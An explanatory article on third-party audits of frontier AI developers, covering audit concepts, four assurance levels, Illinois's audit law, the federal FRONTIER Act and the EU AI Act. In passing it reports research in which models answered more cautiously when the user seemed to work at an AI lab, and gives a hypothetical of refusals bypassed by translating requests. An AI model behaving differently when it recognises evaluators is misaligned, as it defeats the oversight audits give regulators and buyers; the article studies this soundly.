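# Third-party audits of AI developers: independent inspectors, signed findings and published evidence

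## What a third-party AI audit is

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body examines an AI developer's systems and practices and reports whether they meet stated criteria. Other industries have long used similar checks. Accountants audit company accounts, and independent laboratories test consumer goods for manufacturers who want customers to trust them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Frontier AI Auditing* and concluded that rigorous auditing of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, did not yet exist as an established practice. They found scattered outside tests, most of them governed by confidential contracts. Demand has grown since. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will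 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the White House accord behind the pledge does not define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection holds because a promise to hire an auditor commits a company to very little until someone defines what an audit is.

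### The parts of an audit

Accountants call this kind of work an assurance engagement. An Australian standard, *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), defines it as an engagement in which a practitioner gathers sufficient appropriate evidence to express a conclusion. That conclusion should make intended users, other than the responsible party, more confident about how some subject matter measures up against criteria.

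Suppose a developer called Northfield states that version 4.2 of its model, Heron, refuses requests for help in making biological weapons. Northfield is the auditee, the organisation under audit. The auditor is an outside firm. The intended users might be an insurer, a regulator and a hospital group considering buying Heron. The criteria define "refuses", for instance as turning down at least 99 in every 100 requests from a set that includes disguised ones. The evidence includes test transcripts, filter settings and interviews with staff. The opinion is the auditor's conclusion on whether the evidence supports Northfield's claim under those criteria.

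An audit also involves a party who commissions it and a person who does the measuring. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a post by the AI audit firm BABL AI, points out that the auditee, a regulator or somebody else may commission the work, and that the person who does the measuring need not be the auditor. For example, Northfield's own engineers could count the refusals, and the auditor could check how they counted.

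Counting refusals is an evaluation, a term Brundage and colleagues use for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation behind it. They reserve "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An evaluation may serve as evidence in an audit, but the hospital group cannot tell from a 99 per cent refusal rate alone whether Northfield tested the version it sells, or whether someone picked the requests to raise the rate.

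Red teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers try to get past a system's safeguards. One successful attack refutes a claim that Heron always refuses, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence, since the result depends on how skilled the attackers were and how long they tried.

Certification results in a certificate that an organisation meets a published standard, and the certifier may well audit the organisation first. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that AI developers already hold security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2. Those certificates support particular technical claims. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any outside assurance yet covered company-wide governance or compliance with the companies' own safety policies.

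Internal audit is the practice most easily confused with third-party audit, because it shares the name and many of the methods. An internal audit function examines a company's governance, risk management and controls on behalf of the board and reports directly to it. Even if the company hires an outside firm to do all of this work, it still serves the company's own board first. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own.

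Auditors in many trades classify reviews by who conducts them. In a first-party review, the company examines itself. In a second-party review, someone with a direct interest examines it, typically a customer checking a supplier, as with the hospital group's own tests of Heron. In a third-party review, the examiner is an outsider with no stake in the result. Real cases can be hard to classify. Brundage and colleagues list the safety assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic made of each other's systems among recent third-party work, although a direct competitor has a stake in the result. A firm that depends on the auditee's fees may also be called a third party but lack independence, which means freedom from ties of money, control or interest that could bias its judgement.

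### Following the policy, and whether the policy is good enough

Suppose Northfield's safety policy tells staff to test each new version of its model with 500 dangerous requests and to hold back the release if the model answers more than five. In a compliance review, an auditor confirms that staff ran the tests, counted four answers and followed the rule. An adequacy review covers whether 500 requests are enough and whether five dangerous answers are acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) draws this distinction and records that Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

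A favourable compliance opinion on a weak policy can be accurate and still be of almost no use to the hospital group. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors both to verify what the company claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against its policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Evaluation is much harder than verification, as the last part of this section explains.

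### One engagement, from contract to follow-up

The steps below follow the process that Brundage and colleagues propose. When they wrote, developers and evaluators mostly negotiated terms case by case.

**Contract and scope.** The contract sets out what the auditor will examine, why, and who is responsible for what. For Heron, it has to name the version, the settings and the channels through which people reach the model. A narrow scope can mislead even when every finding is right. The public app may run Heron behind a filter that catches weapons requests, while a copy that Northfield supplies to a government customer has different guardrails. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of treating a sound finding about the best-behaved system as a finding about the whole company. They want auditors to be free to widen the scope in response to what they find.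 They also recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, which scientists call pre-registration, so that nobody can change the pass marks afterwards.

**Access.** The auditor of Heron needs to query the model, switch its filters on and off, and ideally test a copy without trained refusals to see how much harm would be possible if the refusals failed. How much access the auditor should have depends on the audit. The tests should run where Northfield's staff cannot see them, because the company could otherwise train its model on the questions. Auditors can also plant distinctive strings, known as canary data, in their test sets and check later models for traces of them.

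Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people. He said an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. If Northfield refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference.

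**Gathering evidence.** Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes several methods that suit the Heron claim. In replication testing, the auditor reruns Northfield's own tests with the same prompts and scoring, which can expose coding errors or a result that depends on a prompt's exact wording. In a methodology review, the auditor checks whether the tests measure the right thing. For example, a model might decline textbook questions about microbes but still explain the difficult practical steps that hold back a would-be weapon maker. The auditor can also attack the safeguards using its own methods. With any of these methods, someone has to confirm that the tested system matches the one customers use.

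A newer difficulty is that a model may respond differently to an auditor than to other users. Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. If Heron can recognise an auditor as a tester, the auditor might therefore record more refusals than other users would get.

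**Draft findings and the company's response.** An auditor might find that Heron refused 4,970 of 5,000 direct requests but complied far more often when testers translated the requests into a less common language. The auditor sends Northfield a draft of the findings. Northfield may correct factual errors, for example by showing that a filter was accidentally off for two days of testing, and may add context the auditor missed, but it may not negotiate the conclusion. Northfield's objections and the auditor's answers stay on the record together, and an arbitrator can consider disputes the two sides cannot settle. Northfield may also fix the fault before publication, in which case readers need to know whether the auditor's opinion describes Heron before or after the fix.

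**The signed opinion.** The lead auditor, the named person who takes responsibility for the audit, signs the report. It gives the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions with the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the main international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, separates unmodified conclusions from modified ones, in which the auditor attaches a reservation, disagrees or declines to conclude. Heron would get a modified conclusion because the claim holds for direct requests to version 4.2 in the public app but fails for translated ones. Northfield's board receives the full report, and the public receives a summary that the auditor attests is fair.

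**Follow-up.** An audit opinion on software goes out of date quickly. If Northfield loosens a filter or connects Heron to a search engine, the refusal rate may change even though the model is the same. Brundage and colleagues propose that each opinion list the conditions it depends on, and that it lapse or be reviewed when one of them changes. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

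### The four AI Assurance Levels

The hospital group can put more weight on the opinion if the auditor looked harder and took less on Northfield's word. Assurance practitioners in other fields commonly distinguish "limited" assurance from "reasonable" assurance, which implies more confidence. Brundage and colleagues extend this distinction into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 corresponds to limited assurance, AAL-2 corresponds to reasonable assurance, and the two higher levels go beyond that.

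| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, over weeks or a few months: queries to several versions, with safety filters on and off, plus some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them | Achievable; early pilots complete | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice, over months: repeats of internal tests, decision records, interviews across departments | That their samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, given investment | $1 million or more |
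| AAL-3, high | The whole company, over years: full access to models, computing records and internal safety communications | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything in AAL-3, plus hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Only that no wholly new evasion technique or unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography is at work | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

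The important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are poorly suited to catching a company that sets out to deceive. At AAL-1, the auditor of Heron could report that three weeks of testing found no reliable way around the refusals. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that rerunning Northfield's internal tests gave the same results and that staff followed the release rule. The auditor would need an AAL-3 audit to say much about whether Northfield keeps another version of Heron, without refusals, for its own use. An AAL-4 opinion should stand even if Northfield had the money, skill and intent to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses for AAL-4 such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

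They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, and Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) likewise compares it to the external evaluations that AI labs already use. They consider one of the first examples to be the review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. They concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. Readers familiar with financial audits may therefore expect more from an AAL-1 "audit" than it can provide.

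The dates and cost estimates also warrant caution. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that large investments begin soon, and in the same paper the authors describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain. Some of them work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in the market they describe. The lead author's institute, AVERI, is slightly less directly involved in that market. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as an action-oriented think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not mainly aim to conduct audits itself.

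### The case for looking from outside

Northfield's engineers know Heron better than any outsider, but they work to a launch date. A safety team that reports to the people who set that date may feel pressure to narrow its tests or sign off early. Close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts even when no one pressures them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise, which helps them spot risks that insiders missed.

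An auditor can read a developer's confidential material on everyone's behalf and publish a conclusion. Publishing all of the material would be a poor substitute, because a full account of how Heron's filters recognise weapons requests would help people get past them, and most buyers could not interpret it anyway. Without a credible check, a careless developer can also make the same claim as a careful one without the expense of being careful, so buyers cannot reward care. One good audit also means the hospital group, the insurer and the regulator don't each have to run their own.

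As evidence, Brundage and colleagues cite tests that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, carried out before model releases. The testers found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This is good evidence for outside testing but weaker evidence for private auditing, since both testers were government bodies. Brundage and colleagues still prefer private auditors under public supervision, because they doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and because they do not want one institution to hold all oversight power. The Frontier Model Forum is more guarded. It supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and describes it as a complement to a developer's internal safety processes, never a replacement.

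### The missing criteria

The most basic objection to AI audits is that suitable criteria for judging frontier AI are mostly missing. Assurance standards require such criteria before an auditor accepts the job. IRBA's *SAAEPS 1* (2018), guidance on sustainability reports from South Africa's audit regulator, lists them among the preconditions of an engagement under ISAE 3000. Criteria for Heron would have to specify how often it must refuse, and whether a request counts if it is in broken French or spread over forty innocent-looking messages.

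Brundage and colleagues write that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists, and that existing regulations generally require companies to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must achieve. The Frontier Model Forum reports that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently, which makes their findings hard to compare. The Center for Democracy and Technology identifies more basic problems: researchers struggle to build tests that measure what they intend to measure, and there is little agreement on which risks matter most. BABL AI argues in the title of its paper that the framework for AI assurance already exists and that the field needs the right content.

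Auditors can partly get around the gap by auditing a company against its own claims, but this lets the company set the standard it is judged by and rewards vague claims. Northfield could pass more easily by replacing "refuses" with "is designed to refuse".

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) answer a broader version of the objection, that the institutions for mandatory outside assessment do not exist yet. They argue that early decisions shape an industry's habits, so delay would entrench bad ones, and they propose starting with frontier models and high-stakes uses. This is a good argument for starting, but it gives the hospital group no reason to trust the first opinions issued.

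Writing detailed criteria quickly is risky because companies train for a test once it becomes the target, and because standards bodies take years to revise their documents while models change within months. Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep the goals stable and let the tests change. They also mention proposals for governments to set a tolerable level of risk and let private bodies work out how to stay below it. Governments have begun work on measurement. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, seeks shared approaches to testing across the network's ten members and calls third-party evaluators crucial. But in September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit entails.

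The objection weakens broad opinions far more than narrow ones. For the claim about Heron, the auditor and the developer can write a criterion into the contract, publish it with the result, and let readers decide whether 99 refusals in 100 is good enough. Nobody can yet write a comparable criterion for the claim that Northfield's safeguards as a whole are adequate, so an auditor who signs that opinion relies largely on a personal view of what "adequate" means.

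## Which laws and pledges call for audits of AI developers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. The requirement starts in 2028. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a similar national audit and add a more demanding check for the largest companies. Six companies have also voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

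These measures differ in whether they require an audit and who chooses the auditor. A company can volunteer for a review. A law can require an audit but let the company hire the auditor. A government can license assessors and require the company to pick one. Or a public body can choose the assessor, as the European Commission may under the European Union's AI Act.

| Design and example | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor examines | How often | What follows a bad finding |
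|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review: White House accord | The company | The company | Whether the company's internal controls work | No set interval | A board committee reviews the report; no penalty |
| Auditor hired under a statute: Illinois Act, FRONTIER Act annual audit | The developer, within rules on competence and financial ties | The developer, with a fee that cannot depend on the result | Whether the developer followed its published safety framework and, in Illinois, some related duties | Every year | The developer publishes a redacted report; an attorney general may sue |
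| Licensed assessor: FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The developer, from those the government has licensed | No clause on payment, but the developer engages the assessor | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | At least every six months | The developer answers in writing; the assessor refers imminent catastrophic risks to the government within 72 hours |
| Assessor appointed by a public body: EU AI Act | The European Commission | Typically the public body, from taxes or a levy | Compliance with the Act, or risks across the EU | When the Commission decides | The Commission can require fixes, restrict the model or fine its provider |

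### Voluntary pledges

In 2023, AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended these commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No federal audit law followed. In September 2026, six companies made new promises to a different president.

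Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Donald Trump signed the accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Each company agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work. A committee of the company's board would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the accord's formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

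The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published the ones that Stan lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, adds that the controls should stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways.

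Developers that sign the accord therefore hire an auditor a month before they hand over the minimum standards. If Northfield, the invented developer from the previous section, had signed, it could hire a firm in December and hand over standards it had written itself in late January. No published deadline covers naming the auditor or publishing its findings.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and cited recent hacking incidents involving AI models. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wanted legal liability and regulation instead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was a start. The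 accord itself says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Jia's objection is hard to answer, because a company that gets a bad report under the accord has promised only to show it to its own directors. The pledge may still be useful as preparation. It should give audit firms paying clients a year before the Illinois requirement begins, and it may expose practical problems, such as a shortage of qualified staff, while nobody faces a fine for them.

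### Illinois: the developer hires the auditor

The Illinois bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored it, argued that safeguards should be in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that the state acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for frontier developers, but neither requires an audit.

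The audit applies to "large frontier developers". A company is one if it has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, and if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. If Northfield used 2 × 10^26 operations to build Heron and took in $900 million last year, it needs an auditor.

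The auditor checks whether Northfield has complied with section 10 of the Illinois Act, which requires it to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" (its documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk). The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The Act does not require the auditor to look for bias or privacy violations.

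Section 10 also requires a transparency report with each new model and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so the audit clause does not cover it. Lawyers have summarised the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues say it covers compliance with the Act's obligations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as covering compliance with the Act's framework requirements, which is closer to the text.

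The Act lists ten topics that the framework must address but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Northfield, for example, must explain how it defines the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, but it chooses that level itself. The audit is therefore mostly a compliance review. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These barely exist for frontier AI, so the first auditors will probably borrow general assurance standards and improvise the technical part.

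Northfield chooses the auditor and pays the fee, and no state office has to approve the choice. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and neither whether Northfield pays nor how much it pays may depend on the result. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that hires consultants with that knowledge could qualify.

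**Access.** The auditor gets all the "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever Northfield publishes under the Act. The clause does not mention staff or computer systems. If auditors mainly need to talk to people, as Maurice Chiodo argues, the contract will have to give them the right to interview staff. Northfield may impose security rules, such as limits on note-taking or a requirement to read documents on its premises.

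The auditor's report must state whether Northfield "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess Northfield's internal controls in detail, describe the audit's method and the kinds of information reviewed, list the staff who took part and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report, "certifying the results of the audit".

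Northfield must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The clause does not require the auditor to keep a copy, and it does not cover the auditor's working papers. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Northfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit.

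If the two state offices ask to see the report, the Act again gives them a redacted version. Northfield therefore has considerable influence over what its own regulator reads. But another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some complete reports, perhaps through litigation.

An adverse audit report does not bring an automatic penalty, a deadline for repairs or a halt to the model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster lists noncompliance with a developer's own framework among the violations, and Levi and colleagues list failure to have the audit done. An auditor's account of a deviation from the framework could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit, although private citizens cannot sue under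 the Act.

The maximum first penalty is modest. It is roughly equal to the minimum price Brundage and colleagues estimated for a moderate-assurance audit, and at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the audit covers. Lawmakers seem to be counting on publicity and companies' reluctance to break the law openly.

Both the framework and the audit become mandatory on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that day may have no history of compliance to examine unless the developer already follows a framework it wrote for California or New York.

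### The FRONTIER Act's annual audit

The FRONTIER Act would apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It would sort these developers by their finances over the preceding 36 months, including those of their affiliates.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None required |
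| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit, plus licensed assessments at least every six months |

A company falls into a tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds. If Northfield took in $2.7 billion over three years and spent $12 billion on AI, it would need the annual audit but not a licensed assessor, because its revenue is too low. A well-funded laboratory that kept its models private and sold almost nothing would need neither, however much it spent, unless an affiliate's revenue put it over the threshold. The revenue test exempts small firms, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model could be.

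The bill also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the computing and money thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Those advances are a reason to lower the computing threshold, but Congress would have to do that.

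The annual audit clause shares whole sentences with the Illinois Act. The developer hires and pays the auditor, under the same bans on financial interests and result-dependent fees. A lead auditor signs and certifies the results. The developer keeps the unredacted report while it has a frontier model deployed and for five years afterward, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

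The audit is narrower in one respect, since it covers only compliance with the developer's own framework. But that framework would have to meet minimum requirements that the Under Secretary sets within 180 days of enactment and reviews every year. Illinois has no equivalent requirements. If the requirements were demanding, a compliance audit would be more informative, because a developer could not pass by following a weak policy.

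The federal bill improves on Illinois by giving the auditor "timely access" to records, personnel and systems as well as documents, though the developer could impose the same limits on copying and note-taking. Unlike Illinois, the bill would also let a developer redact material to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". Since those mechanisms are much of what an auditor examines, a developer could use this ground to redact a great deal. It would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions, so at least one federal office would see the whole report.

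A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day it continues counts as a separate violation, so a developer that refused an audit for a year could owe about $365 million. The US attorney general may also ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general can enforce the section if they opt in to receive reports under it. As in Illinois, the first audit is due on the same day as the framework, which here is one year after enactment.

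### Licensed assessors for the largest developers

Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a federal licence. The annual audit reviews compliance, whereas an IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's governance and safeguards are good enough. The IVO's assessment would also have to cover models that the developer uses only internally.

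Under the bill, a model's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A very useful model may therefore carry more risk than a less useful one. The bill contains no method for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered epidemic. Each private assessor applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether the plan is adequate. The assessors would therefore write many of the missing criteria, with government approval.

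**Licensing.** Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules on licences, conflicts of interest and disclosure of the assessors' funding. Applicants would have to show independence from the AI industry and describe their staff's qualifications. An IVO could subcontract parts of the work but would remain responsible for all of it. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take on a client, so it would never begin if no applicant qualified.

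**Payment.** The weaker annual audit comes with a ban on fees that depend on the result, but the IVO section has no such ban. The developer "retains" the IVO, which presumably means that the developer pays it. The Under Secretary could add a ban through the conflict-of-interest rules.

The developer must give the IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. It may impose security rules only if they are reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in the report.

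The IVO decides how often to report, but it must report at least once every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the official version first. The lead assessment partner, or an equivalent officer, signs the report and certifies that it is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations.

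Suppose Northfield has grown into the top tier and its IVO reports on 1 March that Heron's filters are too weak. By 15 March, Northfield must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the filters. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. By 31 March, Northfield must file its own report, including the IVO's opinion, with the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment. If the IVO later decides that one of its favourable findings no longer holds, perhaps because Heron has gained a new ability, it must file a supplemental report within seven days.

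The exchange could end with a signed opinion that Northfield's response is inadequate, and the bill does not state plainly what would happen next. It leaves regulations to define the circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". The bill is clearer about emergencies. If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who may then suspend or restrict the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the penalty for a violation is up to $10 million a day. A serious weakness that falls short of an emergency would put Northfield under pressure but might not oblige it to withdraw Heron.

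**Records and publication.** Both the developer and the IVO must keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years after the assessment. The annual audit's rule preserves only the report, so this one is better for anyone who wants to check the auditor's work. But the required period is fixed and could end while the model is still in use. Redactions may cover only what is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. If an official thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the original. The Under Secretary and the attorney general can also demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it.

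**Losing the licence.** The regulations would have to require revocation in several situations:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry;
- technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it fails to meet its legal obligations;
- models that it verified turn out to have unacceptable safeguards.

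An IVO can keep its licence in the last case if it reported the weakness and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make.

**Immunity.** Nobody could sue a licensed IVO for losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed, except for wilful misconduct. Only a person who suffered serious physical injury, or the representative of someone who was injured or died, could bring that claim, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its obligations and the Under Secretary's rules could not, as a matter of law, be guilty of wilful misconduct. The clause does not protect the annual compliance auditors, who give the narrower opinion.

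### Assessors appointed by a public body

Under both the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act, the developer ordinarily picks its own examiner. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to public appointment in its clause on ad hoc assessments. At any time, the Under Secretary may require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, or a licensed IVO to submit one, to validate earlier findings, check repairs or follow up a serious incident. The clause does not limit the Under Secretary to the IVO that the developer hired, so a second firm could apparently repeat the first one's work, although the bill does not settle who would pay the second firm.

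Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, and the federal bill would charge them a registration fee. Similar fees could pay for auditors the government selects, so that developers would fund audits without choosing who conducts them. Neither the Act nor the bill uses its fees this way. The next section covers the evidence on who should pay.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power to check whether a provider complies with the Act or to investigate a risk on a European scale. The provider does not choose the experts and cannot replace them after a bad result. However, the Commission decides when to use this power, so some providers may never be evaluated.

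The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers more routine checks. Besides running their own tests, signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators of their choice assess models that pose systemic risks. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It may also skip it if an early search finds nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The search exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, though it gives companies little reason to help increase their number. The evaluators assess a model and do not give an audit opinion on the company behind it.

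### The dispute over the federal bill

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, LegiScan still listed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. That month St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Duball described the White House accord as a stopgap and wrote that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

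Supporters of the bill want one national system. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it, argued that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that it targets only a handful of companies. Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification of AI, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for such verification. OpenAI also supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It is encouraging that a developer supports being audited, but OpenAI also stands to gain if one federal regime replaces several state ones.

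According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the federal bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. The summary names the Illinois, California and New York laws as targets. Some companies would then no longer need an auditor. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would need one under the Illinois law but not under the federal bill. A company that earned $100 million a year and spent $2 billion over three years would need one only under the federal bill.

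Illinois lets developers meet its requirements by complying with a federal regime that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. To qualify, the federal regime must itself require independent third-party audits, a condition that Morrison Foerster notes is missing from the corresponding clauses in California and New York. This would spare developers a duplicate audit while keeping the state's power to require one.

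A safety group had already complained that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

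Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. The criticism about records is justified, because the bill's audit clauses require reports and, for IVOs, the supporting materials to be kept, but do not require a developer to record its safety decisions as it makes them. An auditor who arrives in December may have to reconstruct a March release decision from emails and memory. The criticism about independence applies more to the annual audit than to the IVO system, which at least requires a licence and disclosure of funding, though the developer hires its own examiner in both cases.

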